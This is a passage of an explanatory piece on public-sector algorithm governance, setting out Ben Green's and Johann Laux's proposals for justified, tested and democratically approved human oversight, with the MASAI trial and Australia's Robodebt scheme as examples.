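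Green would let government agencies use algorithms, but not let the algorithms decide alone. Before using one for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is unreliable. The agency would then publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval.

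The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS describes, makes a similar proposal that would require organisations to justify their systems and publish the results of tests of human oversight. He assumes that any individual may be biased or make mistakes, so he also suggests limited terms for supervisors and having several people make oversight decisions together. The EDPS agrees with Green that reviewers cannot make up for a defective system, but puts more emphasis on giving them better training, more time and more independence.

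Green's view of reviewers is too pessimistic as a general rule. The radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, worked well with AI. But the trial supports Green's proposal to require testing before approval, because it tested a particular combination of people and software. Under Green's rules, Australia's government would have had to run its Robodebt pilot before approving the scheme.

Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard if the approvers are overloaded too, like the Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt. A council that received a hundred-page justification for every algorithm might read only the summaries, so someone independent would need the time and expertise to check the evidence first.

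Evidence can also go out of date. Suppose the housing agency showed that its reviewers caught 80 per cent of planted errors when they had twelve minutes per file. That result would not support using the same software with six minutes per file. An approval would therefore have to specify the staffing and caseload the agency tested. A council that wanted to remove two reviewers would have to ask for a new test first.
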